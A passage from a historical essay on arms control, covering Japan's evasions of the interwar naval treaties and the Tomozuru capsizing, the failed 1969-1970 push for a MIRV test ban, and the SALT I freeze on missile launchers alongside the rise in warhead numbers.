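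Japan also cheated by understating the Mogami's design weight, which was about 9,500 tons, 1,000 more than it declared. After repairs, the ships of the Mogami class displaced about 11,200 tons, which was over the Washington limit. Their designers had planned the turrets so that the navy could later replace them with 8-inch ones, which it did from 1939. The treaties no longer bound Japan by then, so the replacement broke no rule, but it showed that a limit on guns was easy to reverse.

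### The capsizing of the Tomozuru

The exemption for ships of up to 600 tons led to a worse result. In 1931 the Japanese navy wanted new destroyers of 1,400 and 1,000 tons. Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese engineering case study, explains that the navy dropped the 1,000-ton type because it had too little tonnage left under the treaty. It instead ordered the Chidori class of torpedo boats to do the same work in coastal waters. They were to stay within 600 tons, reach 30 knots, and carry three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, close to a destroyer's armament.

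The builders saved weight with light alloys and welding, but the guns, turrets and torpedoes were heavy and sat high in the ship. When a ship leans over, its weight and the upward push of the water normally turn it upright. A higher centre of gravity weakens this effect and reduces the angle from which the ship can recover. After launching the Chidori in 1933, engineers found that it was 30 tons heavier than planned and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On trials it rolled more than 30 degrees in a gentle turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the sharper turns as too dangerous. The builders added bulges to the sides of the hull, retested the ship, and declared it fit for service.

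The Tomozuru, the third of the class, had the same bulges. The navy took delivery on 24 February 1934. The ship left for a night exercise near Sasebo at one in the morning on 12 March, with another torpedo boat and a cruiser. The weather worsened, and the commander called off the exercise at 3.25. At 4.12 the other ships lost sight of the Tomozuru's signal light. Searchers found it that afternoon, floating upside down. Rescuers towed it into dock and got thirteen men out alive. Three others had escaped by themselves, and 100 died. The ship had been carrying a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have lowered its centre of gravity. The investigators thought it could not have recovered from a roll of 50 degrees.

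The navy then reviewed the stability of its whole fleet and altered ships throughout 1934 and 1935. The rebuilt Tomozuru had smaller guns, two torpedo tubes instead of four, and a top speed of 28 knots. Japan had planned twenty boats of this class and built four. The next class displaced 840 tons, too heavy for the exemption, and Japan finished those boats as the treaty was expiring.

The exemption gained Japan about 2,100 tons of warships, or 2 per cent of its destroyer allowance, but led to a large programme of repairs. All twenty boats would have come to about 10 per cent. The treaty clearly caused Japan to choose this type, since the navy had first wanted a larger ship, but it did not force the navy to arm the smaller one like a destroyer. Britain built coastal escorts of about 500 tons under the same exemption and gave each a single 4-inch gun. Failure Knowledge Database blames the officers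 who demanded the weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed.

Treaty limits are a weaker explanation for a second disaster. In September 1935 a typhoon struck a Japanese fleet on manoeuvres and broke the bows off two destroyers. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, partly blames the treaties for making the navy demand more fighting power from each ton. But the destroyers' class had been in service for seven years, and Japan had designed it before any treaty limited its destroyers. A battleship ratio of 60 per cent may still have encouraged Japan to make its other ships as powerful as possible. Kobayashi also found an ordinary engineering mistake. Designers had assumed that waves would be twenty times as long as they were high, but in the storm they were only about ten times as long, which increased the stress on the front of these destroyers by 69 per cent. The Mogami, which Japan did design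 under the 1930 limits, was also damaged in the storm. Wrinkles in the plates of its welded bow grew, and its main structure began to fail.

### Japan leaves and the totals go

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, when the London treaty also expired. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* records that in September 1934 Japan's foreign minister had told an American diplomat in Tokyo that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or American one. But at the conference that opened in London in December 1935, Japan demanded the right to a navy as large as theirs, under a common upper limit for all three. When the others refused, Japan withdrew, on 15 January 1936 according to Cultural Japan, an online archive catalogue.

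Agreement on ratios was now impossible, so on 25 March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of each ship but not how many ships a country could build. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* has the text.

Its design limits were stricter than before. The parties could not lay down an 8-inch cruiser, or a 6-inch cruiser of more than 8,000 tons, until 1943, so Britain got the smaller cruisers it had wanted since Geneva. The treaty also banned new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons, and any with main guns of less than 10 inches. This prevented a navy from building a ship just above the cruiser limit and calling it a battleship. Each country had to give the others details of a new ship at least four months before laying it down. The next American light cruisers, the Atlanta class, were smaller ships with 5-inch guns, and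 History of War attributes their size to this treaty.

The limit on battleship guns depended on Japan, which had not signed. The limit was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had all accepted 14 inches, except for two Soviet ships, and Japan was the only remaining opponent. Japan refused on 27 March, and the limit rose to 16 inches.

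The limit of 35,000 tons lasted a year longer. Under Article 25, the parties could exceed it if a country outside the treaty built a larger ship. According to Time, they asked Japan in February 1938 about reports that it was building 46,000-ton battleships, and Japan refused to reveal its plans. That June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

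### Gaps or ratios

The 1930 treaty narrowed the gap in the limits. In the 1920s the five navies had begun 44 treaty cruisers, about 440,000 tons, in a class with no limit on numbers. After 1930 the three largest navies could shift effort into big 6-inch cruisers only by giving up other ships of that class or some destroyers, and Japan used the fully exempt class to build four bad torpedo boats. The 1936 treaty then removed the limits on numbers for every type of ship but restricted designs more tightly, like the 1922 cruiser terms with a lower ceiling.

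Hall concludes that the system's breakdown showed how vulnerable limits are when they leave out some weapons or some countries. The point about countries is well supported. Once Japan was outside the system, the escape clauses meant that its decisions affected the limits on everyone else, and its refusal was enough to undo a gun limit that nearly every other naval power had accepted.

There is less evidence that gaps between types of weapon caused the treaty system to collapse. Large cruisers with 6-inch guns annoyed the British, but no government left because of them. Japan, which made the most use of the gaps, left because of the ratios. Closing the cruiser gap may even have made the ratios harder for Japan to accept. From 1922 to 1930 it could make up for a weaker battle fleet by building as many cruisers as it could afford, but the London treaty took that freedom away. Japan got 70 per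 cent overall, the figure it had once calculated it needed, but only 60 per cent in the heavily armed cruisers it most wanted. It would have had at least as much reason to reject a treaty that covered every type of warship at those ratios.

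## The ban on multiple warheads that was not agreed, 1967 to 1970

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers, but both could still fit their missiles with MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that Smith had argued against in 1969. Officials in Washington had argued over MIRVs for years before the agreement, and during that time they had a proposal to ban them and estimates of what would happen without a ban.

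### How a MIRV works and what it was for

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each. Rockets pushed the warhead into space, burned out after a few minutes and left it to coast to its target. On a missile with MIRVs, the rockets carry a small final stage, called a bus, with its own guidance system and thrusters. The bus steers onto a course for the first target and releases a warhead. It then changes its speed and direction slightly and releases another toward a different target. An older arrangement, the MRV, also released several warheads, but they fell in a cluster around a single target. The American submarine missile Polaris A3 carried three such warheads.

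President Lyndon Johnson authorized the MIRV programme in January 1965. The first flight test was on 16 August 1968, and the air force began deploying MIRVs in 1970 on the new Minuteman III missile. (Kieninger puts the first deployment in 1971 or 1972, which is too late.) All three dates come before the 1972 agreement, so it cannot have started the programme.

American officials justified MIRVs mainly as an answer to anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. A defence with 99 interceptors that each destroy one warhead can stop 99 ordinary missiles, but only 33 missiles with three MIRVs each. A cluster of MRVs was less useful against ABMs because its warheads stayed close together. According to the U.S. State Department minutes of a National Security Council meeting in June 1969, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said one American interceptor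 with a four-megaton warhead would kill all three warheads of a Soviet cluster. One interceptor could not destroy a whole group of American MIRVs.

Kieninger writes that Soviet ABM sites around Moscow triggered the American programme. But he says their construction began in the summer of 1966, a year and a half after Johnson's decision. If those dates are right, the programme began as a precaution against a defence that American planners expected.

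Gerard Smith argued to the Secretary of State in May 1969 that if ABMs were the reason for MIRVs, banning ABMs would remove that reason. But the military also wanted MIRVs so that it could hit more targets. When Nixon asked at the June meeting whether MIRVs mattered for this purpose, Wheeler replied, "Targets." This use did not depend on whether the Soviet Union had ABMs, which helps explain why the United States kept deploying MIRVs after a 1972 treaty limited each side to two ABM sites.

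### Why accurate MIRVs reward striking first

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. A country that fires 500 missiles at 500 silos can expect to destroy 400 missiles, which leaves it with 500 against its opponent's 600.

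If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each of the 1,000 silos, which takes 667 missiles and destroys 96 per cent of the silos. The attacker still has 333 missiles with about 1,000 warheads, while its opponent has 40 missiles with 120. Each side knows that the other could do this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Kissinger later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the attacker would have the advantage even if both sides had equal numbers of missiles and warheads.

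The result depends on accuracy. If each warhead has only a 20 per cent chance of destroying its target, the same attack destroys 36 per cent of the silos, and the victim keeps 640 missiles with 1,920 warheads, nearly twice what the attacker has left. The result also depends on the missiles being in silos at fixed, known positions. Both superpowers also had missiles on submarines, which they could use to retaliate even if every silo were destroyed.

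Smith's agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on its largest missile, the SS-9, by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 accurate warheads, about three for every Minuteman silo. In another set of U.S. State Department minutes from June 1969, Smith cited an estimate that 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a first strike in 1978 if both sides stopped all new deployments. He thought 44 per cent would survive without any agreement. His colleague Spurgeon Keeny thought the second figure could be lower still, but a member of Kissinger's staff noted that an American ABM system could keep it from falling.

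### Why a ban had to come before the tests were finished

The superpowers could watch each other's missile tests because proving that a long-range missile works requires flying it thousands of miles. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* (Laird, 1969) describes one such test. On 18 April the Soviet Union fired an SS-9 into the open Pacific. The Soviets had been testing this type of SS-9 with three re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on the way down. Four Soviet ships formed a large rectangle around the impact area, and an American destroyer observed from inside it.

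An observer who sees a missile release several objects on separate paths can infer that its owner is testing MIRVs. No general would want to rely on such a complicated device without flight tests, so a ban on testing MIRVs would in practice have prevented their deployment too.

Successful tests remove this check. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads under each missile's nose cone. Senator Edmund Muskie told the Senate, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, that once the two countries had deployed MIRVs, they could hardly control them without detailed rights of inspection on each other's territory. The Soviet Union rejected such inspections as too intrusive. A ban that both sides could check from outside therefore had to start before the tests were finished. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments, which held hearings on MIRVs in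 July and August 1969, gave the "point of no return" its own heading in its report.

By June 1969 the United States had flight-tested Minuteman missiles with MIRVs seven times, and it planned 21 more tests over the next year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970. After that, the Soviet Union could no longer use a test ban to verify that the United States was not deploying MIRVs. But the United States could still watch for Soviet MIRV tests, the first of which Kieninger dates to the summer of 1973.

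### Stop Where We Are

In January 1967, State Department officials first proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which covered MIRVs without naming them. That same month, Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, to suggest talks. Kosygin agreed in principle but avoided the subject when the two men met that summer, apparently because the Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles before they negotiated.

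By August 1968 the talks looked close. The American delegation's instructions did not include an offer of a MIRV ban, which the Joint Chiefs opposed, but required the delegates to refer any Soviet proposal for one to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, who later served on the delegation, believes Johnson would have been willing to propose a ban on both MIRVs and ABMs. A few days after the first MIRV test, the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start until November 1969.

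Smith took up the idea again under Nixon with a plan called "Stop Where We Are". Both countries would freeze their numbers of missile launchers and bombers and give up MIRVs, ABMs and mobile land-based missiles. They could test existing re-entry vehicles to make sure they still worked, but could not test new ones. The plan would not restrict laboratory research. Smith argued that it would stop the rapid Soviet build-up of missiles at a point when each side already had enough to retaliate after an attack. The intelligence agencies judged a comprehensive freeze the easiest kind of agreement to verify.

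Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff worried that if the treaty banned nearly everything, any Soviet activity might look alarming, and the United States could not respond without breaking the treaty itself. He asked what would happen if Soviet engineers tested a missile to fix a fault and made it more accurate in the process. Keeny conceded that an agreement might slowly erode this way, but he thought the SS-11, the other missile Lynn had mentioned, could not threaten silos without a new re-entry vehicle. Lynn nevertheless came to endorse the plan, according to Kieninger. Nixon had already called the plan a "gimmick" that neither side would negotiate on.

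A pause in testing was a smaller step and had more support. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, wrote to Nixon in April 1969 to urge an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests, and Muskie and forty other senators backed his proposal that summer. Kissinger advised Nixon that a moratorium would tie his hands. Laird, the Secretary of Defense, was more open to the idea. In his June 1969 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President's Assistant*, he rejected Smith's full plan but thought that a moratorium during the talks could restrain the Soviet Union and keep a MIRV ban possible. He turned against a ban in September because he doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet work on ABMs.

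### The objections of the Joint Chiefs

In July 1969 Smith proposed that both sides suspend tests of MIRVs and MRVs if the Soviet Union started no new missile launchers. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* (1969) gives the military's reasons for refusing.

One objection was to limiting technology at all, which Wheeler called neither desirable nor feasible. A ban on tests might leave the United States without a hedge against Soviet cheating or unforeseen threats. Smith had answered this objection in June, when the Chiefs' representative raised it in the Review Group. He said that if the Chiefs were right, arms control made no sense, because controlling technology was its purpose. He added that the United States had already accepted such a limit in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

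Wheeler also doubted that the ban could be verified. He accepted that the United States could detect a full set of long-range tests if the Soviet Union kept to its existing methods, but he was less confident about other methods. At the June meeting of the Security Council, he had suggested that the Soviets might test MIRVs on a shorter-range missile. This was a reasonable worry, but the people who would have had to do the monitoring were less worried. Jack Smith of the CIA told the Review Group that the intelligence agencies were unanimous on these questions, apart from some footnotes by the Chiefs' representative.

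The Chiefs also objected to what the United States would lose. Wheeler wanted MIRVs to get through Soviet defences and to cover a growing list of targets, including some 300 missile launchers that the Soviet Union was already building and that the moratorium would not stop. The moratorium also covered MRVs, so it would halt operational tests of the Polaris A3, which made up most of the submarine force. Wheeler thought the fair exchange for a halt in Soviet launcher construction was a halt in American launcher construction. The United States had no plans for more launchers, so it would have given up nothing in that exchange.

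He also recalled that the Soviet Union had ended an informal moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961 and then carried out 113 tests in a year. Smith disputed this history in the Review Group, saying that the United States had been the first to declare itself free to resume testing but had chosen not to.

Two of Wheeler's statements are hard to reconcile. In June he told Nixon that a one-year pause would be a problem because the military could not yet be satisfied with its own MIRVs, which implies that a halt in 1969 would have constrained the United States. In August he warned that the Soviet Union would distrust a moratorium if it had concluded from watching American tests that the essential technology was proven. That was a reason to agree to a halt quickly, since each successful American test could only increase Soviet suspicion.

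### The proposals of April 1970

Neither side raised MIRVs when the talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Nixon had told the American delegation not to. In March 1970, a month before the next round was due to begin in Vienna, he asked for four possible negotiating positions, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. Only one of them banned MIRVs. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, an internal State Department memorandum, Spiers (1970) recommended banning MIRVs and setting very low limits on ABMs. He wanted the delegation at least to find out what the Soviet Union would accept.

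Public pressure was growing too. On 9 April 1970, the Senate debated a resolution by Brooke and John Cooper for a mutual freeze on testing and deploying new strategic weapons (Congressional Record, 1970). The Senate passed it by 72 votes to 6. The administration then offered a MIRV ban in Vienna, and the Soviet delegation replied with a different one.

| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
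|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | banned | allowed | banned | required |
| Soviet Union | allowed | banned | banned | refused |

Each country proposed terms that allowed the activity it needed most. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so under its own terms it could have kept manufacturing and storing MIRVs, while the Soviet Union could not even have tested one. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers continue testing until they caught up. They would also have banned the two activities that other countries could not check from outside, while allowing testing, which they could observe.

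A ban on producing, deploying and flight-testing multiple warheads would have removed both problems. John McCloy, who chaired a committee of outside advisers to the President on arms control, recommended something close to this in a letter of 1 December 1970, which survives with Kissinger's reply (Kissinger, 1970). McCloy's committee had concluded in June that inspectors would add very little to what the United States could learn by watching tests. It wanted the Americans to drop the demand for inspection, accept the Soviet proposal to ban production and deployment, and add a ban on flight tests. McCloy pointed out that the United States had never offered to ban flight tests without also requiring on-site inspection.

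### Who prevented the ban?

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the April offer to satisfy Congress and to be unacceptable in Moscow. He has good evidence that they did not want a ban. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger on the telephone that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". A member of the American delegation told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the delegates later asked permission to add a production ban to their offer while keeping everything already in it. The White House refused.

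The demand for inspection is weaker evidence that the offer was meant to fail. The Joint Chiefs had insisted on inspection since 1967, so Kissinger did not invent the demand for Vienna. Nixon told the National Security Council in June 1969 that the United States should raise on-site inspection and "if you give it away get something for it", which sounds more like a bargaining position than a way to kill the proposal. In *Salt I* (1978), Garthoff allows that Kissinger may have meant to drop the demand later as a concession. He calls that idea badly misplaced, because nothing the Americans did gave the Soviet Union reason to think they were serious about a ban. Kieninger quotes no document in which Nixon or Kissinger says that he wanted the offer to fail.

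The White House blamed the Soviet counterproposal for the failure to agree on a ban. Its briefing notes for the 1972 agreement, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), defend the American terms by saying that testing and deployment were the easiest activities to verify, but the next clause contradicts this by describing deployment, along with production, as essentially unverifiable. Whether or not deployment could be verified, a ban on tests would have been the real safeguard, so verification problems do not explain why the United States was willing to ban deployment but not production.

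Kissinger gave three reasons in Time for going ahead with MIRVs. The first was that, in the political climate of the Vietnam War, they were the only funded new offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up. This is plausible and resembles what Wheeler wrote in 1969. But it explains why the White House wanted to keep MIRVs, so it supports Kieninger's view of Nixon and Kissinger's aims.

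The second was that they doubted Soviet missiles could become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. They had heard the opposite from Robert McNamara, Johnson's Secretary of Defense, who warned in January 1968 that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9 could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos, and from Smith's agency, which said much the same in 1969.

Kissinger's third reason was that the Soviet Union ignored American hints to open the subject. The Soviet delegates at Helsinki did say nothing about MIRVs, but the American delegates had orders not to mention them either. Smith thought the Soviet side may have been waiting for the Americans to raise the subject, since the United States was about to deploy the weapon.

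### What the Soviet Union would have accepted

The delegate who spoke to WGBH said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban. They thought a ban would be worth it even though they understood it would leave the United States with a tested MIRV and their own country without one. The Soviet Union had a military reason to want a ban, because it kept a larger share of its nuclear force in silos than the United States did and so had more to lose if silos became vulnerable. The Soviet delegation also raised its own version of a ban again in November 1970.

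There are also reasons for doubt. These were officials' opinions about a decision their leaders never had to make, reported by an American who had wanted the ban. In 1964 the Soviet Union had rejected a freeze that would have kept it behind, and a test ban in 1970 would have kept it behind in MIRVs. Kissinger replied to McCloy on 24 December 1970 that the Soviet delegates had been "extremely coy" when the Americans probed them, and that their renewed proposal seemed a formality. That month the Soviet Union proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, with limits on offensive weapons to come later. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, this would have let it keep modernizing its missiles.

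McCloy thought nobody could know how the Soviet leaders would respond until they received a precise offer they could reasonably accept. He suggested a temporary standstill while the two governments explored a ban. The Soviet Union would stop its flight tests, and the United States would restrict its deployment of MIRVs. He warned Nixon that this might be the last chance to stop Soviet MIRVs. Kissinger promised to consider the idea as part of a wider review of American missiles, but the United States did not propose a test ban without inspection before it signed the 1972 agreement.

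## The SALT I freeze on launchers and the growth in warheads

SALT I consists of two agreements that President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years while the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty. Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1985, the two countries' combined number of missile launchers rose by only 8 per cent, but the number of warheads on them nearly tripled.

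### What the agreement limited

Under Article I of the SALT I freeze, neither country could start building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but each could finish those already under construction. The article gave no number for these launchers, and the figures people quote are American counts of what existed at the time. A protocol did give numbers for submarines. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) reproduces the text with a commentary, and the table below draws on both.

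| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction in 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without giving up others | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

To go above 656 or 740, a country had to dismantle one old launcher for each new one, either a land-based launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine.

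Later accounts get some of these figures wrong. Kieninger lists 740 as the Soviet submarine ceiling, though it was only the starting level. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of an official history, gives the American ceiling as 744 instead of 710.

The agreement did not limit warheads, accuracy or bombers. It also left out mobile land-based missiles. The Soviet delegates argued that neither side had any, so there was nothing to freeze. The Americans wanted to ban mobile missiles because they are hard to count, but dropped the demand six days before the signing. They declared instead that they would consider deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

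The limits on missile size were loose. Neither side could convert a launcher for a light or old missile into one for a modern heavy missile, such as the Soviet SS-9, but the delegations never agreed on what counted as heavy. They did agree that rebuilding could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper and 15 per cent wider would increase its volume by 52 per cent. The Soviet Union later put the SS-19 into silos that had held the much smaller SS-11.

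The negotiators were more careful about gaps in the ABM Treaty, signed the same day. They agreed that neither side would develop an interceptor missile with more than one independently guided warhead, the defensive equivalent of MIRVs, and that they would discuss limits on any future defence based on "other physical principles". The Interim Agreement had no similar provisions for offensive missiles.

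### Warheads from 1970 to 1985

The administration defended accepting fewer launchers than the Soviet Union by saying that the United States had more warheads. In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. According to Kieninger, Haig said that the 1,710 missiles the United States was keeping accounted for about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The Pentagon's published count for mid-1972 was close to his American figure, at 5,700 including bombs on aircraft, but its Soviet figure was only 2,500, so Haig may have been using a projection.

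The following week Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. He was confident that the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union also deployed MIRVs. Smith had warned of a treaty that diverted the arms race into permitted channels, and Kissinger presented such a treaty as good for the United States.

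The best public count for these years is Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, a set of estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The table adds up their figures for land-based and submarine missiles at the end of each year. The columns for all warheads also include warheads on bombers.

| Year | US missile launchers | US missile warheads | US, all warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet missile warheads | Soviet, all warheads |
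|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 4,960 | 1,678 | 1,648 | 2,216 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 7,601 | 2,050 | 2,005 | 2,573 |
| 1974 | 1,710 | 5,768 | 9,324 | 2,266 | 2,227 | 2,795 |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 10,436 | 2,388 | 2,909 | 3,477 |
| 1978 | 1,710 | 7,264 | 10,832 | 2,400 | 4,948 | 5,516 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 10,608 | 2,388 | 6,912 | 7,480 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 11,974 | 2,378 | 9,292 | 10,012 |

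The Soviet figures are less certain. Norris and colleagues had to rely mostly on American intelligence. Where nobody knew how many warheads a missile carried, they assumed either the most it could carry or the number negotiators used. The Pentagon's public counts were always lower than theirs for both countries. At the start of 1981, it counted 9,000 American warheads and 7,000 Soviet ones.

Destructive power also grew less than the number of warheads, because MIRV warheads were smaller. The first Minuteman missile carried one 1-megaton warhead, and Minuteman III carried up to three of 0.17 megatons. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so three of the small warheads destroy about 92 per cent as much area as the large one. But they can be aimed at separate targets, which is what matters in an attack on silos.

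Kissinger's prediction was correct for the five years it covered. At the end of 1977 the United States had 6,976 warheads on missiles, and the Soviet Union had 3,674. But the Soviet Union already led in warheads on land-based missiles, by 2,363 to 2,144, and by 1985 it had three times as many of these as the United States. It took the lead in missile warheads overall in 1981. Kissinger had already told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

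### Why American warheads increased

The American build-up was already under way when Nixon signed the agreement, and its rate hardly changed afterwards. The air force put its first Minuteman IIIs on alert in August 1970, and the navy sent out its first submarine with Poseidon, a missile that could carry ten or more warheads, in March 1971. Norris and colleagues estimate that the number of warheads on land-based missiles rose by 200 each year from 1970 to 1973, as the air force replaced about 100 single-warhead missiles a year with Minuteman IIIs.

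The navy's progress was less even. If each submarine had 16 missiles with ten warheads apiece, the estimates imply that the navy converted seven submarines in 1971, five in 1972, eight in 1973 and eleven over the next five years. The increase in 1973 was probably not a response to the agreement. A conversion took more than a year, so most of that year's eight submarines were probably in the shipyard before the signing.

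The freeze did not bind the United States either. The country had kept the same number of launchers since 1967, and the White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes* acknowledged that, apart from Poseidon, it had no active programme for submarine missiles when the talks began. The next submarine would not be ready before 1978 or 1979 even if the navy hurried. Under the agreement, the United States could have exchanged its 54 old Titan missiles for more submarine launchers, but it did not. The freeze therefore freed no money or engineers for MIRVs.

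Kieninger argues that the agreement nevertheless forced the Nixon administration to put more resources into strategic weapons. This is doubtful for MIRVs, which the administration had already funded, but more convincing for other weapons. In June 1972 Laird told Congress that his support for the agreement depended on money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He also asked for funds to start work on a long-range submarine-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless jet carrying a warhead. These requests fit the "assurances" that Gray found in the Senate hearings. Trident and the B-1 were under way before the agreement, but the cruise missile may be a small but real case of redirection.

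The freeze made almost no difference to the total capability of American forces. Without it, the United States would probably still have had 1,710 launchers in 1977, carrying about the same number of warheads.

### Why Soviet warheads increased

The Soviet case is harder, because the Soviet Union was still adding launchers when it signed. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department account, puts the growth in Soviet land-based missiles at some 200 a year during the talks. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have had about 1,000 more by 1977. A limit that stopped this growth would have been strongly binding and would have given Soviet planners an obvious reason to put more warheads on the missiles they could keep.

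But the land-based build-up seems to have been ending already. Norris and colleagues count 308 new Soviet land-based launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971, 36 in 1972 and 40 in 1973. The agreement let the Soviet Union finish the silos it had begun. It finished few in 1972 and 1973, so it had probably begun few in the two years before the signing. The White House conceded in its notes that the Soviet Union might not have intended to have more launchers than it already had.

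The limit on submarines was more restrictive. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes*, Soviet yards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have reached 80 to 85 in five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles, and the Soviet Union had to give up old missiles to reach those limits. Its land-based launchers fell from 1,587 in 1975 to 1,398 in 1978, while its submarine launchers rose. The exchange was probably a small sacrifice, since it had begun retiring some of the old missiles in 1971, but it would not have needed to make the exchange if the ceiling had left it room to spare.

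In 1985 the average Soviet land-based missile carried 4.6 warheads and the average submarine missile 2.9. Land-based missiles also accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth in missile warheads between 1974 and 1978. Yet the freeze probably constrained land-based missiles less than submarine missiles, because the Soviet Union had apparently almost stopped starting new silos before it signed. If the freeze had caused the Soviet turn to MIRVs, the effect should have been greatest at sea. The comparison is not conclusive, because submarine missiles had less room for several warheads and Soviet engineers may have found MIRVs easier to fit on large missiles.

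The dates also suggest that the treaty did not start the programme. The first Soviet MIRV test came about a year after the signing, which is too soon for the missile to have been designed in response. Kieninger dates the first deployments to 1974, although Norris and colleagues do not count more land-based warheads than launchers until the end of 1975. The Department of Defense history says that the Soviet Union was already developing several new land-based missiles during SALT I. In October 1972 the CIA told Kissinger's arms control committee that it considered the existence of a big new missile confirmed. This missile became the SS-18, which replaced the SS-9.

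The new missiles account for almost all of the increase on land. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists 308 SS-18s at full strength, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s. With ten, six and four warheads each, respectively, these 818 missiles carried 5,840 warheads. The other 580 missiles carried one each, bringing the 1985 total to 6,420.

The Soviet Union had good reasons to build MIRVs even without the freeze, since the United States had them and adding warheads to a missile costs less than building more missiles. Most likely, it would have built them anyway, and the freeze led it to take the programme further. With heavy missiles capped at 308, Soviet planners had more reason to put ten warheads on each one, and later versions of the SS-18 did carry ten, up from eight. Only Soviet budget and planning papers could show how much the freeze added.

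### Was a freeze without a MIRV ban worth having?

Garthoff judged in his 1978 evaluation that SALT I's main failure was not banning MIRVs. The size of the later build-up supports him. If every missile had carried a single warhead, the two countries would have had about 4,000 missile warheads in 1985 instead of more than 17,000. The Department of Defense history makes a stronger claim, that SALT "exacerbated" the arms race because it put no limit on MIRVs and explicitly permitted modernization. That does not follow, because an agreement that permits what countries were already doing does not necessarily make them do more of it.

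By May 1972 it was also late for a ban on MIRVs. At the end of 1971 the United States had about 1,400 more warheads on its missiles than it would have had without MIRVs, and a ban would have required removing them under inspections that the Soviet Union opposed. The better opportunity was in 1969 and 1970, before the Americans finished testing. Garthoff's criticism therefore applies more to those earlier decisions than to the text Nixon signed.

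The freeze became more valuable once missiles could carry many warheads, because each extra SS-18 would have added ten. A hundred extra heavy silos would have added 1,000 warheads, nearly half as many as the entire American land-based force carried. The Soviet Union might never have built those silos, but in 1972 the United States had no other way to stop it from doing so. The United States gave up nothing it planned to build in return for the freeze.

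MIRVs were a good substitute for extra launchers for covering more targets but a poor one for surviving an attack, because an enemy that destroys the silo of a ten-warhead missile destroys all ten warheads. A limit on launchers but not MIRVs can therefore make a force both larger and more vulnerable. This vulnerability worried Pentagon planners in the 1970s, who feared that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all the Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack.

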